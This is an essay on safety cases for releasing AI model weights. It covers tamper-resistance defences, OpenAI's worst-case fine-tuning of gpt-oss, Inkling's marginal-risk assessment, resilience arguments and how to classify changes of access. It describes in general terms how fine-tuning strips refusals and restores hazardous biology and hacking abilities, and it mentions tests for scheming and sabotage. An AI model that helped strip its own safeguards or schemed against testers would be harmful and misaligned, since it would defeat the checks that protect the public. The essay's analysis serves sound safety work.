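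On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, an undefended seven-billion-parameter model scored 65.4% after 125 attack steps, and the model with gradient sealing scored 34.1%. The best earlier defence scored 34.8%, so gradient sealing improved on it only slightly. In cybersecurity, the scores were 43.8% without a defence, 30.2% with gradient sealing and 31.1% with the best alternative. The attacks ended after 150 steps, far fewer than in the filtering experiment.

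The method did worse when Li and colleagues tested whether it could stop models from learning facts about invented authors. It did not help on a model with nine billion parameters, where the attacked version scored 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the highest score among attacked versions that remained useful was 86.2% with the defence, compared with 53.7% without it. The nine-billion-parameter model's score fell to 45.1% when the defender had the attacker's exact training data, but a real developer would not normally have that data.

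None of the 2026 results matches the 10,000 steps that filtered models withstood in 2025. The inventors of the defence also obtained these results, on models with at most nine billion parameters. Inventors' results have differed enough from other people's in the past that a developer should wait for independent tests.

### What a claim about tamper resistance could say

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make harmful changes more burdensome. A developer therefore cannot use tamper resistance to restore the claim that safeguards stay in place. It could make a more limited claim about cost, such as:

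*Until a stated date, an attacker with stated skills and resources would need to spend at least a stated amount to restore a stated dangerous ability in this model.*

| What the developer states | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| The dangerous ability | The test reflects real help with causing harm |
| The attacker | The testers had at least the same skill, data and money |
| The cost | The total includes working time and the search for data, and no tested method was cheaper |
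| The date | The estimate allows for cheaper computing and better attacks |

Because people share altered copies, a developer who claims that removing the safeguards would take too many resources has to show this for the most capable person or group likely to restore the ability and pass on the result. It isn't enough to show that removal would take more resources than the novices in the example safety case have.

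The filtering experiment supports part of such a claim because it tests a named ability against a specific amount of training, with a clear result for one type of model. Converting that result into a cost is harder. If thousands of training steps cost tens of dollars, the cost of computing alone would not deter even the novice, and the claim would depend on the cost of finding suitable data and on how well the multiple-choice test represents real danger. Supplying the information through a search tool may also be cheaper than retraining, if the information is available somewhere.

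### A target that keeps moving

The main objection to relying on tamper resistance is that outsiders keep their copies of the weights, and removing the safeguards will become cheaper as computing prices fall and researchers publish better training methods.

Suppose the cost of removing the safeguards halves every year. To stay above the novice's $30,000, it would have to start at $240,000 for three years of protection and about $31 million for ten. The halving rate is invented, but if the cost falls steadily at any rate, long-term protection requires a much higher starting cost than short-term protection.

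There is still a good case for further research. Data filtering was more than ten times as effective as earlier defences and used less than 1% of the training compute, so defences may still be far from their limit. AISI considers training data curation one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers ran them for longer or during pretraining, though they also say that defences added after training may face fundamental limits. Such defences would also offer some protection if someone stole a developer's unpublished weights.

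A delay can also be valuable. If a safeguard held for a year against everyone likely to share an altered copy, other people could use that year to fix vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders. The developer would have to show that these people were likely to do so, and that the remaining risk would be acceptable after the year.

Current evidence suggests that outsiders with the weights can remove most safeguards in minutes or hours, not a year. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data appears to take more effort, but how much more is uncertain. A developer can reasonably use filtering as one layer of protection, but needs a different main argument for publishing the weights of a model that could help cause large-scale harm.

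## What can justify an open release if safeguards cannot?

A developer that wants to release a model's weights can still argue that the release is safe enough, but the argument must hold for copies whose safeguards someone has removed. Three arguments might do this. In terms of the uplift model, they concern how much the unprotected model helps, what people could already do without it, and how many attacks society would stop anyway.

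| Argument | Main claim | Evidence | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Even a version trained to be dangerous could not give serious help | The developer's own attempt to train such a version | It treats one team's best attempt as a limit on what anyone could do later |
| Low marginal risk | The release adds little to what people can already download | The same tests on existing open models | Each release changes what later models are compared with |
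| Resilience | Defences outside the model keep the harm acceptable, or defenders gain more than attackers | Records of defensive use, patching times, screening of dangerous orders | The defences may not be ready in time |

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could retrain it extensively.

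The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests cut refusals to almost zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions, including ones about errors in laboratory procedures, the area where it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

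They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, using a version without refusals for the biology tests. In biology, they also compared the results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
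| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
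| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline on long answers about biological threats but fell short of experts at debugging protocols. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and web browsing helped the fine-tuned model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking and came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches.

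OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Its decision to release the model therefore drew on both inability and low marginal risk.

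The inability finding depends partly on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. The model mostly scored lower than o3, so it was presumably below High too. But most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and o3 may have been close to the threshold, since OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a few weeks before the finding.

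### How long the test result holds

Let C be the dangerous ability that the developer reaches in its test, and W(t) the highest ability that any outsider could reach with the same weights at time t. If H is the level at which the model becomes too dangerous, the safety case needs

W(t) < H for every later time t that the case covers

The test shows only that C < H on the day of release. C may well have been higher than W then, because OpenAI used its own training methods and few outsiders had any as good. But C is fixed, while W(t) can rise as people publish better methods and cannot fall, because they keep the old ones.

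The gpt-oss study contains some evidence that further gains would be hard. In cybersecurity, none of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. In biology, letting the model answer a question many times and choosing the most common answer didn't help. The model had also been trained extensively before release, which probably left less ability to draw out.

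Other findings leave more room for an attacker to improve the model. The training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but a well-funded group could make them unnoticed while searching open-source code for flaws.

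Computing also gets cheaper, so the same budget will later buy more training than the original test covered. A developer therefore needs a margin between C and H and a reason to think later methods will not close it.

A developer can reply that by the time outsiders can make an old model dangerous, they will probably have a better one to start from. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6. A misuser choosing between them has little reason to spend millions on improving gpt-oss. This reply is reasonable, but it is not an inability argument, because the developer concedes that the old model may be dangerous by then and argues only that it no longer makes a difference.

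### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

A marginal-risk argument starts by comparing a release with the open models that already exist. Thinking Machines used one when it published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It released a smaller version on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Neither was among the most capable models available. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company therefore mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

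The company's own tests of Inkling covered three areas. The first set tested the model's knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model used tools. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were comparable to those of other open models.

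Four outside organisations tested the models before release:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including on self-harm and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Thinking Machines reports that, in each area, testers either found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or found safeguards no weaker than those of existing open models. Only the finding about abilities offers much reassurance about deliberate misuse, because someone intent on misuse can remove the safeguards. The finding about safeguards is more relevant to ordinary users, who mostly leave them on.

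The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous abilities. The altered versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. This test is narrower than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training for compliance but no further training in biology or hacking. The test therefore measured something close to the pre-mitigation model. That omission matters for Inkling because the company designed it for customisation and offers it for fine-tuning on its hosted service, Tinker.

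Outsiders would also find the assessment hard to check, since the post states its conclusions without scores. The programmer Simon Willison observed that Inkling's model card, the document describing the model and its tests, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. The conclusion may still be right, because Inkling trailed the strongest open models and had four outside testers, more than many open releases get. But another developer could not reuse the comparison without knowing which models were in it and whether testers had removed those models' refusals too.

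### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal-risk arguments is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the invented example from the section on estimated risk, the developer would tolerate an uplift of 0.3D a year. Suppose four developers release models in turn, each adding 0.1D to the existing risk. All four pass if reviewers consider them separately, but together they add 0.4D.

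Imprecise tests make such increases hard to detect. Suppose the margin of error is three points and each new model scores two points above the best existing one. No developer could show that its model was better than the last, yet after ten releases the best score would be 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this in their study, where some results were uncertain by several points. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases does not lead to a dangerous model.

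Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a related objection to the gpt-oss decision in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They say that OpenAI compared its model against a changing baseline, under internal rules and with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A careful developer that compares its model with whatever others have released can end up adopting the standards of the least careful developer.

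Releases also help other developers build their next models. Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its Inkling model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A comparison of capabilities made on release day leaves out what others will build with the new model.

Supporters of the argument can reply that withholding a model prevents no harm if misusers can already download an equally good one. Thinking Machines makes this point, noting that defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level. The reply holds for a model that is no better than the alternatives. The objection applies when developers each make a small increase and treat it as zero. Reviewers could address this with a fixed baseline, comparing every new model with those available on a set date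 and adding up the increases since then.

Comparisons can also err on the side of caution. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open competitors, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those competitors. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is the safer error for a developer claiming that its model adds little risk.

How quickly the baseline moves depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The four-month lag equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber abilities.

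A finding that a frontier model would add too much risk may therefore hold for only a few months. Suppose a developer withholds its model's weights because no open model comes close. If another company releases the weights of an equally capable model four months later, the marginal risk of releasing the first model falls to almost nothing, although that model is as dangerous as before. Something like this happened to o3, the ceiling in the gpt-oss study. By January 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 had an index score of 148.2, slightly above o3's 147.3, though the uncertainty ranges overlap and the index does not measure biology specifically.

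These lags are averages over general tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, estimates that the lag has been roughly three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, but cautions that indexes like Epoch's test models with simple, standardised software. Models may do better with the tools their developers trained them to use. A developer should measure the lag for the particular harm in its safety case.

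### Whether society can cope

A developer whose model would add serious risk can argue only that defences elsewhere will limit the harm. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for relying on such defences, arguing that a model usually lacks the information to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. A phishing email, for example, may contain an ordinary message about a deadline, with the danger on the web page it links to. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

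Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners and lists of dangerous links are. They want testers to look for new offensive abilities in models early enough for defenders to prepare, and they want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has little incentive to discover a danger it cannot fix. They allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the context. They accept that a closed model has an advantage, since its provider can monitor requests and identify misusers afterwards.

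Their view explains why refusals always gave limited protection, and it weakens the assumption that a closed model is safe because it refuses. It doesn't show that the necessary defences outside the model exist. They judged that open models posed low marginal risk in automatically finding software flaws, but that was before models could write working exploits with little human help. They acknowledge that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society, and a safety case would have to show that somebody is bearing it.

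The invented example gives an idea of how strong the defences would have to be. In that example, publishing the weights produced an uplift of 0.89D, and the limit was 0.3D. Suppose better defences stop a share s of all attacks that would otherwise succeed, whether or not the attacker uses the model. The uplift becomes (1 − s) × 0.89D, which meets the limit only if s is at least 66%. Stopping half the attacks would be a great achievement, but the uplift would still be above the limit.

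Defenders benefit from open models, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 break-in. It used GLM 5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. But we cannot tell from one incident whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, and a provider could meet the same need by giving vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions.

Attackers may also act before defenders do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Patching is normally a defence, but here the published patch helped the attacker until users got the update. A software maker might shorten that delay considerably, and a developer relying on resilience should check whether the delay has been shortened.

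Biology probably leaves defenders less time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that information about pathogens is already available and the hard steps are physical, such as obtaining materials and growing cultures. If they are right, screening orders of synthetic DNA could stop many attacks even when everyone has the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly weaponise dangerous viruses with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. They disagree largely about whether the physical steps will remain difficult for someone with a very good AI assistant, so laboratory studies with novices would be better evidence than written tests.

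### Staged access

A developer can try to strengthen the defences before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. A small group of defenders would use the model first to find and patch weaknesses, as when Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders might then fine-tune the model to build security tools, and vetted researchers might study its internals. The public would get monitored access before the developer published the weights.

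Thinking Machines also proposes hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage, and says it offers most of the benefits of openness at a lower risk than releasing the weights. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells hosted fine-tuning, but the conclusion fits the differences between the two kinds of access described earlier. The stages need not end in an open release, and the company says a model it holds back today could become less risky as defences improve.

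Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, how to measure society's readiness, or what should make a developer stop. A safety case would need answers to all three questions. Özcan and colleagues similarly want stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users, and they want experts in each field to lead the defensive work.

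The time open models take to catch up with closed ones limits how long the stages can take. If a competitor releases an open model with a dangerous ability four to seven months after a closed model first shows it, defenders have about that long to prepare, whatever the first developer decides. That may be enough time to patch important software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

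In July 2026, companies argued publicly over many of these claims. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

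On 24 July, a group of companies published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) reported 25 signatories that day. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's full text.

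Most of the letter concerns the economy. The signatories say that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue against prohibition because attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and because open weights let many more people find flaws and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

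Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He considered dangerous ones potentially riskier than closed models because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not stop misuse, he argued, because the misusers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

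He also agreed with much of the letter, including its points on access and customer control. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted each model tested before release to settle the question.

Both sides of the debate over open models have commercial interests. Open models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune. Companies with closed models benefit when open competitors face more scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the government adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence,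 but they don't show which side is right.

Neither document is a safety argument for a particular release. The letter defends open weights as a category, without distinguishing a small model from one that could help build a weapon. Amodei's tests would distinguish them, but capability tests alone cannot show whether defenders would cope.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, also argues for testing open models as strictly as closed ones. One objection is that such reviews are pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, including through fine-tuning. A better reply may be that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed. The objection is much weaker against a review that measures what the model can do without safeguards than against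 one that only counts refusals.

### Which argument suits which model

The choice of argument depends on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further.

| Ability of the altered model | Argument that fits | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Well short of serious help | Inability | A margin for better training methods in future |
| Serious help, but no more than existing open models give | Low marginal risk | A fair comparison and a limit on the total increase |
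| Serious help beyond that of any open model | Resilience | Defences that already work, or will work before misusers can act |

A developer may need different arguments for different harms. A model might be too weak to help with biological weapons, which allows an inability argument for that harm, while its hacking skills match those of models already available. After the Firefox results, a developer could hardly argue that a model as capable as GLM 5.3 is unable to help with cyberattacks. If a model is also more capable than every open competitor, current evidence about resilience is unlikely to support publishing its weights, and the developer would do better to keep hosting it.

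None of these arguments can use the old safeguard evidence unchanged. The measurements of how hard the safeguards are to evade, how much time bans add and how well the provider's classifiers perform all describe obstacles that a person with the weights can avoid. The tests of the pre-mitigation model are still useful, but an inability argument has to extend them to versions with specialist training. A marginal-risk argument needs the same tests on other open models, and its baseline has to be the risk with those models available instead of the risk with no assistant. A resilience argument needs new estimates of how many attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do.

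## Is opening access a change to the system or to its deployment?

Suppose a developer has a sound safety case for an assistant behind an API and later decides to offer fine-tuning or publish the weights. If it treats this as a change to the system, its engineers will look for altered parts and retest them. If it treats this as a change to the deployment, they will ask who the new users are and what those users might do. A developer in a hurry could also choose a label to avoid work, arguing that the model file hasn't changed.

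### Where the sketches put access

Buhl and colleagues classify access both as part of the system and as part of its deployment. Their table of what a safety case contains lists access in the system specification, next to the architecture, the training process and the safeguards. In a footnote, they include who can access the model, and how, in its operational context. When they explain the scope, they give fine-tuning after launch as an example of a change to the system, and wider access as one of a change to the deployment context.

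Offering fine-tuning to customers changes both the system and its deployment. Buhl and colleagues define development to include fine-tuning, so a customer who orders a fine-tuning job is developing a system that is already deployed. But they reserve "developer" for organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, which excludes the customer. Their definitions therefore leave open who should update the safety case when a customer changes the model.

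Buhl and colleagues also let each developer decide which changes require an updated case. In their sketch, the developer writes a new case once further training exceeds 10% of the computing used for pretraining, or about 10²⁵ operations. A customer can remove refusals with far less training than that. This doesn't matter in their sketch, which is an inability argument and does not rely on refusals. But if a developer used the same rule in a safeguard argument, the removal of refusals would be the most important change, and it would not trigger a new case.

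Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) treat access as part of deployment in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which gives a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They say a real safety case should specify whether the developer releases the model in stages or worldwide, and through an API or as open source. Nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline, so they think the safety case for one may need more foresight and a more future-proof risk analysis.

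Their template also shows that an inability argument can depend partly on the developer hosting the model. The developer tests the model's ability to help with known kinds of attack. It cannot test for kinds nobody has thought of, so it commits to monitoring the model's use and the wider threat, revising the safety case if something new appears, and responding effectively. If it published the weights, the test results would still hold, but it would lose much of the monitoring and most of its means of responding. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Writing out that argument would have made the dependence on hosting easier to see.

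Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues assess what they call a macrosystem, which includes the models, the other software and the people who keep everything running safely. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. Users are part of the deployment setting around the macrosystem. On these definitions, adding a thousand API users changes the deployment setting, while running a copy of the weights without the reviewers creates a different macrosystem.

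Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues say that a developer must have its case reassessed to extend the deployment period, but they give no matching rule for widening access. They describe staged deployment, however, in which the developer widens the scope gradually so that real use never differs much from test conditions. A developer can do this with hosted access, but publishing the weights expands access from a limited group to everyone in one step.

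Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) considers a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to undermine its own safety tests. The sketches are hypothetical and do not represent company policy. One of them limits the contexts in which people may use the model, because the developer has to validate each context separately. It gives three options:

- Employees use the model for a short list of internal tasks, such as writing code.
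- Vetted outside customers also use it for a few valuable purposes, such as pharmaceutical research, and lose access if they break the terms.
- Anyone can use it through a public API, and the developer treats all outside use as one sensitive context.

This comes closest to a rule for later changes, since a developer has to validate the new contexts before moving from one option to the next. But the options do not include public weights or fine-tuning by customers.

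| Sketch | Where it puts access | What it requires when access changes later |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | In both the system specification and the operational context | The developer must set its own rule |
| Goemans and colleagues | In the deployment context | A procedure for revising the case when the context changes, with new threats as the example |
| Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues | Users in the deployment setting; monitoring software and staff in the macrosystem | Reassessment for a longer deployment, but no rule for wider access |
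| Anthropic | In a list of permitted contexts | Validation of each new context, with no rule for fine-tuning by customers or public weights |

### The argument for "deployment"

None of the sketches gives a reason for its choice of label, so the arguments for each label have to be built from their definitions. The simplest argument for "deployment" is that, at the moment of release, the published weights are identical to those on the developer's servers, so the developer's tests of the pre-mitigation model apply equally to both.

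A safety case is also always relative to a context, so it can stop applying without any change to the system.

A change of deployment can still be major. The alignment routine that brought down Ariane 5 had worked without trouble on Ariane 4. For the people who wrote the routine, the move to Ariane 5 was a change of environment, but for the new rocket's designers it was a change to the system, because the two groups drew the system's boundary in different places.

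Treating opened access as a change to deployment also prompts engineers to consider who will have the model. The example safety case concerns novices, but publishing the weights gives the model to well-funded groups too. Engineers who looked only for altered parts of the system might overlook those groups.

The weakness of this argument is that the weights stay identical only until someone trains them, and customers pay for fine-tuning because they want different weights. Even before anyone trains a published model, its users can run it without the developer's classifiers, which were part of the system the developer tested.

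### The argument for "system"

A developer that makes a safeguard argument has assessed a model together with its safeguards. If it publishes the weights, people will use the model without many of them. This changes the system that was assessed, not just its deployment, in the same way that removing an aircraft's emergency brakes changes the aircraft even if the engines stay the same.

Feakins and colleagues give this view some support. They list both limiting who can use a model and placing guardrails on it as ways to reduce risk. If restricted access is itself a safeguard, a developer that opens access removes one even if it leaves all the others running.

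Fine-tuning strengthens the argument because each training job produces a new set of weights that nobody had tested when the developer wrote its safety case. If the developer had made the same change itself, it would have called the result a new version of the system.

Calling this a change to the system can be misleading, because the original system usually remains. After a developer publishes a model's weights, its hosted assistant can keep running with every safeguard in place. There are then two systems, and the developer needs a safety argument for each. The argument for the hosted assistant may also need work, because attackers can practise on the published copy.

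The label could also fail in ordinary record-keeping. Many organisations review a change when somebody edits a file or replaces a component. Publishing weights involves neither, so a process that looks only for those events would miss it.

### What safety engineers do about each kind of change

Engineers review changes to the system and changes to its deployment because either can invalidate evidence, as Jaradat and Graydon warn. Classifying a change as one or the other mainly affects where they look first.

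Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give an example from their work on aviation safety at NASA's Ames Research Center. An aircraft steers itself along the centre line of a runway, using a camera and a neural network. The danger is that it strays too far and runs off the side. Denney and Pai describe two things separately:

- The operating context combines what the aircraft is doing, the conditions around it and the state it is in. In the example, it is taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind.
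- The barriers are the measures that stop a fault from becoming an accident. There are five in the example, including runtime monitoring, a backup for the controller and emergency braking.

A change to a barrier affects its integrity, the probability that it works when needed. Engineers put the new probability into the risk model and calculate the remaining risk. When the context changes, they must describe how an accident could happen under the new conditions and set a separate safety target for that context. If the overall limit is one runway excursion per million taxi operations, and 10% of operations take place in the context described above, they check that no more than one excursion occurs per 100,000 of those operations.

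Denney and Pai do not discuss access to AI models. Applied to that problem, their concepts suggest the following differences.

| | If the developer records a change to the system | If the developer records a change of context |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers ask | Which barriers changed, and how often will each one fail now? | Who and what will the system meet that it did not meet before? |
| What they redo | Barrier tests and the remaining risk | The ways harm could happen and the target for the new context |
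| What they might overlook when access opens | New users with more money or other aims | Safeguards that no longer run |

The method for setting targets doesn't apply directly to misuse. How often an aircraft taxis on a wet runway at dusk depends on the weather, but a misuser can choose the form of access that suits them. If 1% of customers can fine-tune a model, that 1% may include most of the people who want to misuse it. A developer therefore cannot estimate the risk from a form of access by its share of the traffic.

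Denney and Pai also warn of "practical drift", in which operators relax barriers step by step to improve performance. Each step seems harmless because no accident follows, but the risk rises above the originally approved level. They compare this to drivers keeping up with traffic that is moving faster than the speed limit.

Hosted fine-tuning could drift in the same way. A provider might start with ten vetted customers, extend the offer to a hundred, raise the limit on training data and finally let customers retrain models they have already tuned. If it compared each step only with the one before, it might never find a reason to stop. It should compare each step with the access its safety case originally covered.

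To detect drift, engineers need measurements from systems in use. A provider can collect these from a hosted model but not from downloaded copies. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner" who either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. Releasing the weights publicly narrows that choice, because the developer can then spend only on defences elsewhere in society.

### Four changes of access

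The two labels are easiest to compare on particular cases. The four below run from a routine expansion to a full release.

**A new region on the same API.** The developer starts selling its assistant in another country, with the same weights, servers and classifiers. Under the system label, nothing has changed, so nothing needs review. Under the deployment label, the developer would ask whether the classifiers work in the local language, whether its identity checks can handle local documents and how many more people might attempt harm. A few weeks of testing might answer these sensible questions.

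Hosted fine-tuning lets vetted customers produce versions of a model with weakened refusals. A customer may also build its version into a public product, whose users nobody has vetted. If the developer treats this access as a change to deployment, it can look safer than the public API, because fewer people have access and the provider knows who they are. If the developer treats it as a change to the system, it would notice the new versions but might give the vetting too little credit. It might also conclude that it needs a separate safety case for every version, which would be unworkable.

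Fine-tuning could weaken even a safeguard that the provider runs itself. One of the Anthropic sketches relies on detectors that read patterns inside the model and end a session if they find signs of a harmful plan. If the developer builds these detectors before the last stages of training, it has to rebuild and revalidate them unless the patterns stay stable through those stages. A customer's fine-tuning is one more stage of training, so the provider would have to check that the detectors still worked on tuned versions.

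A cloud partner might hold weights it cannot alter and run the model in its own data centres, with the developer's safeguards in place. This could count as a change of deployment, because users get the same service from different data centres. It could also count as a change to the system, because different people now operate part of it, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues include those people in the macrosystem.

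The main risk, which neither label identifies, is that someone obtains a copy of the weights and alters it elsewhere. A partner that cannot alter the weights may still be able to copy them, or may lose them to a thief. The claim that the partner cannot alter the weights also needs checking. The developer can test encryption or hardware that prevents alteration, but if only a contract forbids it, the developer is relying on the conduct of the partner and everyone it employs.

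Releasing a model's weights publicly changes its deployment, because anyone can then use the model, not just known account holders. It also changes the system, because the model loses most of its safeguards. Both descriptions are correct but incomplete. A developer that treats the release only as a deployment change might update only the line about access in its safety case. If it treats the release only as a system change, it might wrongly assume that it could reverse the release if the results were bad, as it can with most changes to a system.

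Because the weights are identical in all three cases, the deployment label puts the new region, the cloud partner and the public release in the same class, although the new region may need only a few checks and the public release defeats the whole safeguard argument. The system label separates the new region from the public release but leaves the partner's classification unclear. A developer that used either label to decide how much to review would get at least one of these cases badly wrong.

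### Sorting changes by the claims they affect

A developer could instead go through its safety case and mark each claim that loses support, without first deciding what kind of change it is making. Among the four cases, the list is short for the new region and long for public weights.

*Defeater Cards* already proposes something similar, a form for recording doubts about a safety case. Whoever records a doubt names both the component it affects and the operating context in which it applies, so they don't have to choose between the two. They also record the version of the system and the events that should prompt another look. In one example, the claim that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions fails if there is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. The drone is the same, but the evidence for the claim no longer covers the conditions it is flying in.

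Recording the affected component and context also guards against two opposite errors. After opening hosted fine-tuning, a developer could ignore its effect because the classifiers still run, or abandon the whole safety case because refusals no longer hold.

There are several objections to sorting changes this way:

- **A developer can only mark claims that it has written down.** Few people would list "nobody outside the company has the weights" as a claim while nobody outside the company does. Monitoring software may not help either, because *Defeater Cards* notes that current tools for keeping safety cases up to date need triggers set in advance and do not handle changes of context. The developer would have to note the form of access that each claim assumes when it first writes the case.
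- **The old claims may omit a new danger.** A public release might help attackers against a different product, which the original safety case had no reason to mention. Feakins and colleagues say that safety management always begins by defining the system and its context and identifying the hazards. A developer that opens access should repeat that step as well as checking its old claims.
- **A list of failed claims does not show how much the risk has risen.** Denney and Pai make this criticism of earlier methods that used measurements only to test the arguments in a safety case. They point out that part of an argument can fail without any harm to safety. The developer still has to estimate the risk again.
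- **The developer would be judging its own case.** An outsider can easily check whether weights are public, but it takes time and expertise to judge whether a claim still has enough support.

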